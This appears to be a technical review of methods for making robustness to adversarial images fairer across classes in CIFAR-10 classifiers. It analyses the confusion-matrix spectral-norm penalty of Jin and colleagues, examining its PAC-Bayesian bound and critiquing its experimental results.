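| Augustin_WRN_ext | 0.526 | 0.335 | 0.654 | 0.319 | 0.105 |
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.218 | 0.652 | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Rebuffi_R18 | 0.302 | 0.121 | 0.447 | 0.326 | 0.193 |
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.194 |

*GF-Score* concludes that more robust networks tend to have larger disparities between classes. This holds when disparity is measured as the difference between class scores, but not when it is measured by the Gini coefficient. The five CIFAR-10 networks with the highest average scores also have the five lowest Gini coefficients. Wu2020 has the smallest difference and Augustin2020 the largest, yet Augustin2020's lowest class score is more than four times as high as Wu2020's.

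The paper presents the score as a certified lower bound on the l2 perturbation needed to change a prediction, but the formula has no term for the network's slope. Lowering the softmax temperature makes a network more confident without changing any prediction. At a low enough temperature, every correctly classified image would score close to 1.25, even if it lay next to the decision boundary. For an ordinary network, the score therefore can't be a certified bound for each image.

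The score may still be a useful indicator of robustness. The CIFAR-10 networks' ranking by average score had a correlation of 0.66 with their ranking by robust accuracy on RobustBench. Choosing the temperature that best matched the networks' clean accuracies raised the correlation to 0.87. Cats and cars also ranked lowest and highest, respectively, in the attacks by Tian and colleagues. But the networks differ in architecture, training data and training method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of layer norms.

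### Direct evidence and a possible experiment

A limited literature search found no experiment that varies the layers' spectral norms and reports robust accuracy by class. The closest is the weight decay test by Benz and colleagues, in which the pattern of clean accuracy across classes hardly changed between strengths of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. However, the cosine similarity they used doesn't measure the size of the differences between classes. If every class's accuracy moved halfway towards the average, the similarity would still be 1, so this test could miss a much narrower gap.

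A direct experiment could extend the comparison of regularisers suggested earlier to individual classes:

1. Adversarially train the same network on CIFAR-10 without a cap and with several caps that include batch normalisation, using several random seeds for each.
2. Train comparison networks with dropout or weight decay, tuned to reach the same average robust accuracy as the capped networks.
3. Decide in advance which epoch to test, or average the weights over many epochs, to steady the worst-class figures.
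4. Measure clean accuracy and robust accuracy for every class, using AutoAttack at several budgets.
5. Measure margins and local Lipschitz constants for each class on the test images.

If the capped networks did better on the worst class than comparison networks with the same average robust accuracy, the cap would have made robustness fairer beyond the effect of reducing overfitting in general. Measuring margins and local Lipschitz constants would show whether the worst class's margins had grown or the network had become less sensitive to small changes in its images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a robust accuracy of 25% on one class has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A single pair of runs therefore could not reliably detect a difference of one or two points.

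Testing certified networks would take less computation, because anyone with a trained BRONet or LipNeXt could calculate certified accuracy for each class without running an attack. Training several versions with the same Lipschitz bound but different loss temperatures would then show whether a higher temperature favours the easy classes.

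## Penalising the spectral norm of the confusion matrix

In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) penalise the spectral norm of a network's confusion matrix under attack instead of limiting the norms of its layers. They derive the penalty from an upper bound on the worst class's robust error. Unlike a limit on the layers, it can act on some classes more than others.

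### The worst class as a matrix norm

Each column of the confusion matrix C adds up to the robust error of one class, so the largest column sum is the worst-class robust error. This largest sum is the matrix 1-norm ‖C‖₁, the most by which C can multiply the sum of the absolute values in a vector, just as the spectral norm σ(C) is the most by which C can multiply a vector's Euclidean length. If the vector p lists the class frequencies, Cp gives the share of all images that the network wrongly assigns to each class, and these shares add up to the overall error. This error is an average of the column sums weighted by p, so it is highest when all images belong to the worst class.

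The spectral norm is related to fairness too. With K classes, the vector whose entries all equal 1/√K has length 1. Multiplying it by the transpose of C gives each class's error divided by √K, and the length of the result is the root mean square of the class errors. A matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm, so

σ(C)² ≥ (average error)² + variance of the error across classes.

The same argument applied to C itself replaces the variance of the errors with the variance in how many mistakes each class attracts. For a given average error, the spectral norm is lowest when every class has the same error and attracts equally many mistakes, and it then equals the average error. This gives a reason, without any statistical theory, to expect that lowering the norm could make a network fairer. The paper's theory addresses a different problem, that training can only lower errors on training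 images.

### From training errors to new images

The proof starts from a theorem by Morvant, Koço and Ralaivola (2012), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification*. The theorem covers a Gibbs classifier, which draws a network at random from a chosen distribution each time it makes a prediction. Their confusion matrix has true labels in rows, so it is the transpose of the one here, but the two have the same spectral norm.

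Each misclassified training image adds a single entry of 1/m_j to the matrix, where m_j is the number of training images in its class. The training matrix is thus a sum of many small random matrices, and a matrix version of Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a sum strays from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − η, the training matrix and the true matrix of the Gibbs classifier satisfy

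σ(C_true − C_train) ≤ √( 8K/(m_min − 8K) · [D + ln(m_min/(4η))] ),

where m_min is the size of the smallest class. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen distribution over networks and a prior distribution fixed before seeing the data. Morvant and colleagues wanted to control error rates, for which the 1-norm would have been the natural choice. They used the spectral norm because they had a concentration inequality for it and none for the 1-norm.

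Jin and colleagues then pass from random networks to a single trained one. As in the proof by Farnia and colleagues, they add random noise to its weights, which at least half the time must change no score by as much as γ/4. The steps are:

1. Discard the noise that changes scores by more than this. The divergence D at most doubles, plus a small constant.
2. If the trained network misclassifies an image, a noisy copy either misclassifies it too or gets it right by a margin of at most γ/2. Count all such images as errors of the noisy copies.
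3. Apply the theorem of Morvant and colleagues to the noisy copies.
4. If a noisy copy has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training image, the trained network has a margin of at most γ. Count all of these images as errors of the trained network.

The result bounds the trained network's true matrix by its training matrix C_γ, which includes images that the network classifies correctly by a margin of γ or less. Steps 2 and 4 also rely on the fact that increasing an entry of a matrix without negative entries can't lower its spectral norm.

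As written, steps 2 and 4 have a gap. The proof claims that every entry of the matrix can only grow, but noise can change which wrong class has the highest score. Suppose the network gives an attacked cat scores of 2.00 for "dog", 1.99 for "frog" and 0 for "cat". The noisy copies might classify it as a dog half the time and a frog the other half. An entry of 1 then becomes two entries of 0.5, and the norm of that column falls from 1 to 0.71. The column total still behaves as claimed, but the spectral norm doesn't depend only on the totals. Counting an image against every wrong class that comes within γ of the true class would restore the inequality, but it would make the matrices larger and the bound weaker.

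The method for calculating how much noise a network tolerates, which *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) also describes, comes from *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017). If the noise in layer l has spectral norm σ(U_l), no more than 1/n of the layer's own norm in a network with n layers, the scores change by at most

e · B · P · (σ(U₁)/σ(W₁) + … + σ(U_n)/σ(W_n)),

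where e is about 2.72, B is the largest length of an input and P is the product of the layers' spectral norms. In the two-layer network with norms 3 and 2, noise of 1% in each layer changes the scores by at most 2.72 × 6 × 0.02 = 0.33 times the input's length. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, D is the sum of the squared weights divided by twice the noise variance.

### Adding the attack

Farnia and colleagues had to assume that the gradient has a minimum length in order to limit how much the attacker's perturbation changes when the weights change. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* avoids this assumption by tracking the lowest margin that any perturbation within the budget can produce.

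Suppose that replacing one set of weights with another changes the margin at any input by at most A times the input's length. If a clean image has length at most B and the attack budget is ε, the perturbed image has length at most B + ε. Let x₁ be the perturbed image at which the first network has its lowest margin. The second network's margin at x₁ is at most A(B + ε) higher, and its own lowest margin is no higher than its margin at x₁. The same argument works with the networks swapped, so the two lowest margins differ by at most A(B + ε). The attack therefore only replaces B with B + ε in the bound. CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1 have length at most 55.4, so with B = 55.4, an l2 budget of 0.5 increases this factor by only about 1%.

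Jin and colleagues apply this result to the confusion matrix, but the gap in the earlier steps remains. A small change in the weights can also change which wrong class the strongest attack produces.

Finally, they replace the spectral norm of the true matrix by its 1-norm, which can be larger by a factor of up to ν. Leaving out a smaller logarithmic term, the bound is

worst-class robust error ≤ ν · σ(C_γ) + c · ν · √( K · (B + ε)² · n² · h · log(nh) · P² · F / ((m_min − 8K) · γ²) ),

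where c is a constant, h is the width of the layers, and F is the same sum of ratios as in the bound by Farnia and colleagues.

The part with σ(C_γ), which can be called the confusion term, measures errors on attacked training images. The rest is the weight term, which depends on the spectral norms of the layers through P. Spectral normalisation and the Yoshida–Miyato penalty lower P, while the confusion-matrix penalty lowers σ(C_γ) without limiting the layers' spectral norms.

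Unlike the bound by Farnia and colleagues, this one doesn't improve when we rescale the network. Dividing all scores by 6 also divides P and every margin by 6, so we have to divide γ by 6 as well for the same images to count as errors. Both terms of the bound then stay the same.

### How much the change of norm can cost

The size of ν depends on how the errors are arranged. The table shows five confusion matrices for ten equally common classes. The ratio is the worst-class error divided by the spectral norm.

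| Errors | Average error | Worst-class error | Spectral norm | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every off-diagonal entry is 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |
| One class has errors, 0.05 towards each other class | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3 |
| One class has errors, 0.10 towards each other class | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 |
| One class has errors, all 0.45 towards one other class | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |
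| Nine classes have errors, each 0.05 towards the tenth | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

In the first matrix, every class has the same error, and the spectral norm equals the worst-class error. In the second, a single column holds nine entries of 0.05, so the norm is 0.05 × √9 = 0.15, a third of the worst-class error. In a 10-class matrix with zeros on its diagonal, the worst-class error can't be more than three times the norm, because a column has at most nine nonzero entries. For 100 classes, the limit is √99, or almost 10, times the norm.

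To test how large ν gets, Jin and colleagues generated a million random confusion matrices for ten classes. The highest ratio was 1.16 and the average 1.06, and they conclude that the step loses little. But if the entries are random and independent, the columns tend to have similar sums, so the matrices are already nearly fair. The test therefore gives little evidence about the unfair matrices that the method is meant to improve.

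Real networks probably lie between the random matrices and the extreme case. In the adversarially trained network of Xu and colleagues, robust errors ranged from 34.3% for cars to 82.7% for cats. Their root mean square was 57.5%, so the spectral norm was at least 0.575 and the ratio at most 1.44. A guarantee for unseen images must use ν = 3 instead, because nobody knows the true confusion matrix. The confusion term is then below 1 only if σ(C_γ) is below a third. Since the spectral norm is at least the average error, the average robust error on the training images must also be below a third.

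A matrix can have a lower spectral norm but a higher error in its worst class, as the third matrix does. Its norm is a third lower than that of the first matrix, but its worst-class error is twice as high. The norm is lower because the other nine classes have no errors. A penalty on the spectral norm is therefore partly a penalty on average error, and its effect on the worst class depends on how training lowers the norm.

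### Where the theorem applies

The theorem requires every class to have more than 8K training images. The 8 comes from the matrix inequality, which bounds the chance of a deviation t by

2K · e^(−t²/(8V)),

where V is the sum over the classes of 1/m_j. A later step in the proof needs 8V to be below 1, and V is at most K/m_min. With equally large classes, the whole training set must have more than 8K² images. Morvant and colleagues call this "not too strong a limitation", which is true for ten classes but not for a hundred.

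The theorem requires more than 80 training images per class for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000. It requires more than 800 for CIFAR-100 and more than 1,600 for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Both have 500 images per class, so the theorem doesn't apply to their original training sets. Jin and colleagues used these two datasets in their experiments. Some of the experiments added millions of images from a diffusion model. This could satisfy the condition, but the bound would then cover new images from the same diffusion model, not new photographs.

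Even on CIFAR-10, the bound is too loose to be useful. With η = 0.05 and D = 0, which would mean the network had learned nothing beyond the prior, the theorem for Gibbs classifiers allows the two matrices to differ by up to 0.41. The version for a single network allows 0.60, which rises above 1 once D reaches about 20. A network that tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and whose squared weights sum to 100 has a D of 500,000. By comparison, the error rate of one class measured on 5,000 images has a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points, if the network was fixed in advance.

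The related bound on average robust error exceeds 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10. With ν = 3 and the same constants, the weight term here would be about 30 times as large, because it depends on the number of images in the smallest class instead of the whole training set. Adversarial training also loosens the bound, because it makes the combination of layer norms, P² · F, much larger than ordinary training does, according to *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*.

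Jin and colleagues tested the idea behind the weight term by adding random noise to trained networks instead of calculating the bound. They looked for the largest noise variance at which none of 50 noisy copies lost more than 5% of its training accuracy. This variance was 0.14 after PGD adversarial training, 0.17 after TRADES and 0.21 with the confusion-matrix penalty. The network with the penalty also had the most robust worst class and the smallest gap between training and test accuracy under attack. These results fit the theory, but they compared only three networks. The test also allowed individual scores to change a great deal, whereas the proof limits the change in every score on every input.

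The proposition covers l2 attacks on plain feedforward networks with ReLU, while most of the experiments use l-infinity attacks on residual networks. The type of attack has little effect on the size of the weight term. For l-infinity attacks, the factor B + ε becomes √d times the corresponding l-infinity quantity. For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, this product is about 57, compared with at most about 56 for l2. For a simple residual network, a similar bound on average robust error adds 1 to each layer's norm in the product. Neither version includes batch normalisation, which can make a network much more sensitive than its weight matrices suggest.

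The bound is best read as a reason to try the penalty, because it does not predict how much the worst class will improve. Its weight term is also so large that lowering the confusion term hardly changes the bound.

### Making the penalty trainable

Gradient descent can't lower σ(C_γ) directly because the matrix counts errors. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no prediction, so the matrix stays the same and the gradient is zero. Jin and colleagues use the chain rule to split the gradient into two parts. The derivative of the spectral norm with respect to each entry of C_γ is easy to calculate, so only the derivative of each entry with respect to the weights needs a substitute.

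The substitute is a second matrix, L, with the same layout and zeros on its diagonal. Where C_γ counts the images of class j that the network assigns to class i, L sums a loss over those images and divides the total by m_j. The loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's output and the true label. As the paper orders the terms, this divergence would be infinite for any prediction that isn't completely certain. The intended order is presumably the reverse, which gives the ordinary cross-entropy, −ln(probability of the true class).

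Suppose the network gives an attacked image of a cat a probability of 0.2 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog". The image contributes 1.61 to the sum for cats labelled as dogs. If training changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.5, the image still counts as an error, so C_γ doesn't change, but its contribution to L falls to 0.92. The gradient of L can therefore guide weight updates before any prediction changes.

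The chain rule also requires the rate at which an entry of C_γ changes with the matching entry of L. Jin and colleagues replace this unknown rate with its sign, which they assume is positive. They compare this to ordinary training, where lowering cross-entropy is expected to reduce the number of errors. The sign gives the right direction, but using it alone amounts to assuming that all pairs of classes are equally easy to improve. A small fall in the loss corrects many of the cats labelled as dogs if most of them lie close to the decision boundary, but it may correct none if the network is very confident in its mistakes.

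The gradient of the penalty Ψ with respect to the weights is then

the sum over all i ≠ j of G_ij · (gradient of L_ij),

where G_ij is the rate at which σ(C_γ) changes with entry (i, j) of C_γ. The full training loss is

average loss on attacked images + α · Ψ,

where α sets the strength of the penalty, with a default of 0.3.

The margin γ defaults to 0 or 0.1. Training adds it to the scores of all the wrong classes, much as Lipschitz-margin training does, so an image stays in the penalty until its true class leads by more than γ. At γ = 0, the image drops out as soon as the network classifies it correctly. A larger γ lowers the weight term of the bound but adds more images to C_γ. The bound is infinite at γ = 0, so it applies to a network trained with that setting only if we then evaluate the bound at a positive margin.

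In practice, the method works as follows:

1. At each epoch, attack all the training images and fill in C_γ.
2. Compute the matrix G from the singular value decomposition of C_γ, and keep it for the whole epoch.
3. For each batch, compute the ordinary loss and the entries of L, weight the entries by G, and update the network.

The decomposition takes almost no time because the matrix is only K by K. Most of the extra time seems to go into attacking the whole training set again. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, an epoch took 664 seconds with TRADES and 997 seconds with the penalty. Reusing the attacked images from the previous epoch to fill in the matrix reduced this to 705 seconds. Jin and colleagues also tried recomputing G for each batch, which took 1,089 seconds per epoch. A batch of 128 images has only about 13 from each CIFAR-10 class, so its confusion matrix is very noisy.

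### The penalty as a weight on pairs of classes

Let u and v be the vectors of length 1 for which Cv = σ(C) · u and uᵀCv = σ(C). The vector v is the direction that C stretches most, and u is the direction of the result. Adding a small amount t to entry (i, j) changes uᵀCv by t · u_i · v_j. The vectors u and v also shift slightly, but they already maximise this product, so their shift has no effect to first order. If the largest singular value is distinct from the second-largest, then

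G_ij = u_i · v_j.

Because C has no negative entries, we can choose u and v without negative entries too. The penalty therefore never rewards a mistake.

Consider three classes, cat, dog and lorry, with the confusion matrix

C = [0 0.3 0.1; 0.4 0 0.1; 0.1 0.1 0].

The columns add up to errors of 50% for cats, 40% for dogs and 20% for lorries. The spectral norm is 0.429, with v = (0.94, 0.21, 0.27) and u = (0.21, 0.94, 0.27). The last column of the table shows the weight each type of mistake gets in training. It assumes that α = 0.3, γ = 0, the classes are equally large, and the ordinary loss is also cross-entropy on attacked images. A correctly classified image has a weight of 1, and a mistake has a weight of 1 + α · K · u_i · v_j.

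| True class | Predicted class | Error rate | u_i · v_j | Training weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | Dog | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1.80 |
| Dog | Cat | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Cat | Lorry | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.23 |
| Lorry | Dog | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.23 |
| Dog | Lorry | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.05 |
| Lorry | Cat | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.05 |

Cats labelled as dogs get by far the most extra weight. Lowering the rate of this error from 0.40 to 0.35 reduces the spectral norm from 0.429 to 0.387. Dogs labelled as cats are almost as common but get hardly any extra weight, and lowering their rate by the same amount reduces the norm only to 0.427. Lorries labelled as dogs are a third as common as dogs labelled as cats but get more extra weight, because "dog" is the most common wrong label.

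The weights can also change abruptly. If training lowered the rate of cats labelled as dogs to 0.25, the rate of dogs labelled as cats would become the largest entry. The weight u_i · v_j for dogs labelled as cats would jump from 0.04 to 0.72, while the weight for cats labelled as dogs would fall to 0.15. Since the method usually updates G once per epoch, its emphasis could alternate between two such errors. With more classes, the weights may be more evenly spread, because each class is likely to be confused with several others.

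Jin and colleagues present the penalty as an alternative to explicitly reweighting classes. They found that the least robust class on the training images may not be the least robust on the test images, so a method that weights classes by their training performance can give extra weight to the wrong ones. Fine-tuning with FRL or FAAL reduced the agreement between the class rankings on the training and test images, while their own method preserved more of it.

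The penalty is itself a form of reweighting. It multiplies a weight for the true class, v_j, by a weight for the predicted class, u_i, and applies the product to the loss on each mistake. If only one of ten classes has errors, spread evenly over the other nine, u_i · v_j is 1/3 for every mistake. With the default α, each misclassified image then gets a training weight of 2, so the penalty acts as a class weight that applies only to misclassified images. If all off-diagonal entries are equal, every mistake gets a weight of 1.3, whatever its class.

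Unlike the weights in FRL and FAAL, these weights depend on the whole pattern of confusion and apply only to images that the network misclassifies or, when γ is positive, nearly misclassifies. But the pattern still comes from the training images. If attacks on those images mostly turn cats into dogs while attacks on new images mostly turn deer into horses, the penalty will concentrate on the wrong pair of classes, just as a class weight can concentrate on the wrong class.

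## What the confusion-matrix penalty achieved in experiments

Jin and colleagues tested the confusion-matrix penalty mainly on CIFAR-10, by fine-tuning adversarially trained networks and by training new ones. They did not cap the layers' spectral norms in any of these experiments. Unless stated otherwise, the robust accuracies in this section come from AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 for l-infinity attacks and 128/255 (about 0.50) for l2 attacks.

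### Two epochs of fine-tuning

The main experiment used two wide residual networks (WideResNet-34-10) trained with TRADES. One was also trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which shifts both the weights and the images in a direction that raises the loss, so that training favours weights that tolerate small changes. Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned each network for two epochs with the penalty at strength α = 0.3.

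The experiments compared the penalty with FRL, which reweights classes and enlarges the perturbation budgets of some, and FAAL, which trains for the worst mix of classes. The table gives percentage robust accuracy under l-infinity attack, with FRL shown at two limits on how far a class's error may exceed the average.

| Fine-tuning method | Epochs | TRADES, average | TRADES, worst class | TRADES-AWP, average | TRADES-AWP, worst class |
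| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 52.51 | 23.2 | 56.18 | 25.8 |
| FRL, 5-point limit | 80 | 49.97 | 35.4 | 46.50 | 27.7 |
| FRL, 7-point limit | 80 | 51.30 | 34.6 | 46.53 | 28.6 |
| FAAL | 2 | 50.91 | 35.3 | 49.87 | 30.6 |
| FAAL with AWP | 2 | 52.45 | 35.4 | 53.93 | 37.0 |
| Penalty, γ = 0 | 2 | 53.46 | 36.3 | 54.65 | 37.0 |
| Penalty, γ = 0.1 | 2 | 53.38 | 35.6 | 54.49 | 37.6 |

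Starting from TRADES, the penalty at γ = 0 raised robust accuracy by 13.1 points on the worst class and by about 1 point on average. The worst class accounts for all of the average gain. Excluding each network's worst class, the average of the other nine fell from 55.8% to 55.4%. Starting from TRADES-AWP, the worst class gained 11.2 points, but the overall average fell by 1.5 points and the other nine classes lost about 3 points on average.

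On the worst class, FAAL with AWP was 0.9 points behind the penalty at γ = 0 when starting from TRADES and level with it when starting from TRADES-AWP. Both methods narrowed the gap between the best and worst classes by about the same amount. For the TRADES model, the gap fell from 53.9 points to 42.2 with the penalty and 42.1 with FAAL. For TRADES-AWP, it fell from 51.8 to 39.9 with the penalty and 39.2 with FAAL. The penalty's advantage was in average robust accuracy, which was 1.0 points higher than FAAL's for TRADES and 0.7 points higher for TRADES-AWP.

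Jin and colleagues write that their method also had better clean accuracy than FRL and FAAL in this experiment, but they don't give the figures.

Under 20-step PGD, fine-tuning from TRADES raised worst-class accuracy from 27.1% to 44.6%, a gain of 17.5 points. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, the gain was 13.1 points, because worst-class accuracy was 8.3 points lower than under PGD in the fine-tuned network but only 3.9 points lower in the original. For FAAL with AWP, it was 7.9 points lower. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have overstated how much both methods help the worst class.

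The experiment has no control in which the network is fine-tuned for the same two epochs with α = 0. A few more updates at a new learning rate can change worst-class accuracy on their own. In the tests by Wei and colleagues described earlier, it changed by 4.6 points in two epochs without any fairness method. An effect of that size couldn't explain all of the 13-point gain, but it could explain part of it, and it is much larger than the penalty's lead over FAAL.

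### Training new networks

Jin and colleagues also trained 18-layer residual networks (PreAct ResNet-18) for 200 epochs, adding the penalty to TRADES. The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10. CFA adjusts the perturbation budget for each class, and WAT gradually shifts weight to the classes with the highest losses.

| Method | Average clean | Worst-class clean | Average robust | Worst-class robust |
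| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 82.72 | 55.8 | 47.38 | 12.9 |
| TRADES | 82.54 | 66.1 | 49.05 | 20.7 |
| CFA | 80.82 | 64.6 | 50.10 | 24.4 |
| CFA with TRADES | 80.36 | 66.2 | 50.10 | 26.5 |
| WAT with TRADES | 80.37 | 66.0 | 46.16 | 30.7 |
| FAAL | 82.20 | 62.9 | 49.10 | 33.7 |
| FAAL with TRADES | 81.62 | 68.9 | 48.48 | 33.6 |
| Penalty, γ = 0 | 83.51 | 68.9 | 49.92 | 33.8 |
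| Penalty, γ = 0.1 | 82.86 | 69.7 | 49.73 | 34.9 |

The penalty should be compared with TRADES, because TRADES alone accounts for part of the rise from 12.9% to 33.8% on the worst class. Compared with TRADES, the penalty at γ = 0 raised clean accuracy by 1.0 and 2.8 points and robust accuracy by 0.9 and 13.1 points.

CFA had slightly higher average robust accuracy than the penalty, but its worst-class robust accuracy was at least 7 points lower. FAAL came within 0.1 points (one test image) of the penalty on worst-class robust accuracy, but its worst-class clean accuracy was 6 points lower. The version of FAAL built on TRADES matched the penalty on worst-class clean accuracy but had lower averages.

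These scores depend a lot on how each group trains its baselines. Zhi and colleagues also used an 18-layer residual network and AutoAttack at 8/255, but found worst-class robust accuracies of 18.8% for standard adversarial training and 24.5% for TRADES, 6 and 4 points higher than the same baselines here. Their own method, CODAT, reached 32.3%, but because the baselines differ so much, we can't tell whether it is better or worse than the penalty.

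The figures for all methods may also be somewhat too high. Jin and colleagues report the best results under AutoAttack, but they don't explain how they chose them or whether the average and worst-class figures come from the same epoch. If they chose the best epoch using the test images, this would inflate worst-class accuracy more than average accuracy, because worst-class accuracy fluctuates more between epochs.

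The confusion-matrix penalty does not seem to work by reducing overfitting, though a cap on the layers' spectral norms may. When Jin and colleagues plotted accuracy under 10-step PGD during training, the curves for TRADES looked similar with and without the penalty, on both training and test images. They conclude that the penalty neither causes nor fixes overfitting to the training attacks.

On CIFAR-100, TRADES had an average robust accuracy of 23.6% and an average clean accuracy of 54.6%. With the penalty at γ = 0, these were 25.2% and 57.4%. The robust accuracy of the worst class was 1% with TRADES, 3% with either version of FAAL, and 3% or 4% with the penalty.

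### Attacks with an l2 budget

Jin and colleagues also trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against l2 attacks, which are the attacks covered by the bound behind the penalty. Standard adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 68.0% on average and 42.6% on the worst class. Adding the penalty raised these to 69.5% and 47.5% at γ = 0, and to 69.3% and 48.4% at γ = 0.1.

FAAL with TRADES reached 46.4% on the worst class, but its average robust accuracy was about 64%, 5 points below the penalty's. This is the penalty's largest lead over FAAL in any of the experiments. The penalty also had the highest average clean accuracy, at 89.6%, compared with 88.8% for standard adversarial training and 86.6% for FAAL with TRADES.

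There are no figures for TRADES alone in this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the 5-point improvement on the worst class came from the penalty.

### Networks trained with generated images

Some of the most robust networks for CIFAR-10 were trained on millions of extra images from diffusion models. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned such networks from two sources: Pang and colleagues, who trained theirs in 2022 with 1 million generated images, and Wang and colleagues, who used 50 million in 2023. The table gives percentage accuracies before and after up to two epochs of fine-tuning at γ = 0.1.

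| Data, attack and network | Average clean | Worst-class clean | Average robust | Worst-class robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, WideResNet-28-10 | 88.61 → 88.24 | 75.4 → 78.5 | 61.04 → 60.53 | 33.8 → 37.8 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, WideResNet-70-16 | 89.01 → 88.67 | 75.4 → 80.2 | 63.34 → 62.74 | 35.1 → 39.3 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, WideResNet-28-10 | 95.16 → 94.87 | 88.9 → 90.7 | 83.63 → 83.21 | 64.5 → 67.8 |
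| CIFAR-10, l2, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 → 94.98 | 89.3 → 91.3 | 84.86 → 84.20 | 67.0 → 69.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, l-infinity, WideResNet-28-10 | 65.19 → 64.93 | 26 → 32 | 31.30 → 31.06 | 0 → 4 |

For every network, worst-class accuracy rose on both clean and attacked images, while average accuracy fell by less than 0.7 points. At γ = 0, the averages changed by less than 0.4 points, and worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 1.8 to 3.5 points.

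On CIFAR-10, these gains are far smaller than those in the main experiment. The smaller network of Pang and colleagues already had a worst-class robust accuracy of 33.8%, 10.6 points higher than the TRADES network had before fine-tuning. The extra images may already have helped the weakest class, although the two networks also differ in architecture.

The missing control, fine-tuning without the penalty, matters more here because extra fine-tuning alone could plausibly change the worst class's accuracy by 2 to 4 points. All four CIFAR-10 networks improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but a systematic effect of fine-tuning is no less likely. There are also no results for FRL or FAAL on these networks.

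### How precise the worst-class scores are

Each CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so an accuracy near 35% on one class has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The difference between two networks tested on different images would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. The error is usually smaller when both networks are tested on the same images, because only images that one network classifies correctly and the other doesn't contribute to it. If there are 100 such images among the 1,000, the standard error is about 1 point.

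The 13.1-point gain over TRADES is much larger than this. Its standard error would be only 2.4 points even if no image were classified correctly by both networks. The 0.9-point lead over FAAL is only nine images and could easily be chance. The 1-point lead over FAAL in average accuracy is more reliable because it is measured on all 10,000 test images.

The worst classes of two networks may also be different classes, in which case their accuracies are measured on different images. In addition, the lowest of several measured accuracies is, on average, below the true lowest accuracy. If two classes both have a true robust accuracy of 36%, the lower measured figure will be about 35.1% on average. This bias works slightly against methods that make the classes more equal, because they leave more classes close to the lowest accuracy.

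Standard errors based on the test images don't account for randomness in training. Jin and colleagues report no repeated seeds or error bars, so how much their results would vary between runs is unknown. Two variants of the main experiment, which computed the confusion matrix in different ways, both gave a worst-class accuracy of 36.1%, close to the original 36.3%. This suggests that fine-tuning from a single starting network is fairly stable, but it doesn't show how much results would vary between starting networks or between networks trained from scratch.

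On the larger datasets, worst-class scores mean very little. One image changes a class's score by 1 point on CIFAR-100 and by 2 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has only 50 test images per class, so the rise from 0% to 4% on Tiny-ImageNet is a difference of two images. A score of zero can also occur by chance. If 20 of the 200 classes had a true robust accuracy of 8%, there would be a 27% chance that the network got every test image wrong in at least one of them.

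*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* instead reports the average over the worst 10% of classes for both datasets. That is 10 classes of 100 images or 20 classes of 50, so each average covers 1,000 images, as many as in one CIFAR-10 class. Jin and colleagues don't report this measure for their adversarially trained networks.

### Sensitivity to the strength of the penalty

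The penalty's effect on the worst class depended heavily on α. Jin and colleagues varied α for PreAct ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with γ = 0, and measured robust accuracy under l-infinity attack.

| α | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 47.38 | 12.9 |
| 0.1 | 49.02 | 21.5 |
| 0.2 | 49.76 | 24.4 |
| 0.3 | 49.92 | 33.8 |
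| 0.4 | 49.13 | 30.1 |

The row for α = 0 doesn't fit the rest because it gives the figures for standard adversarial training, although the method adds the penalty to TRADES, which scored 49.05% and 20.7%. If the other rows build on TRADES, setting α to 0.1 had almost no effect. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 gained 2.9 points on the worst class, and most of the improvement came between 0.2 and 0.3.

The jump of 9.4 points between neighbouring settings, followed by a drop of 3.7, may mean that the method needs careful tuning, or it may partly be noise between runs. Jin and colleagues say they chose α = 0.3 based on these results, and mention no separate validation images. If they tuned on the test images, the headline result is probably slightly overstated.

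Changing γ affected the worst class much less. As γ rose from 0 to 0.4 with α fixed at 0.3, worst-class accuracy stayed between 33.2% and 34.9%, while average accuracy fell steadily from 49.9% to 47.7%. This gives little reason to use a value above 0.1.

In the main fine-tuning experiment, an epoch took about 8% longer with the penalty than with FAAL and AWP. The faster version of the penalty, which reuses attacked images from the previous epoch, took less time than FAAL and had nearly the same accuracy as the full version (53.31% on average and 36.1% on the worst class). Even at the speed of plain TRADES, FRL's 80 epochs would take nearly 15 hours, compared with about half an hour in total for the penalty.

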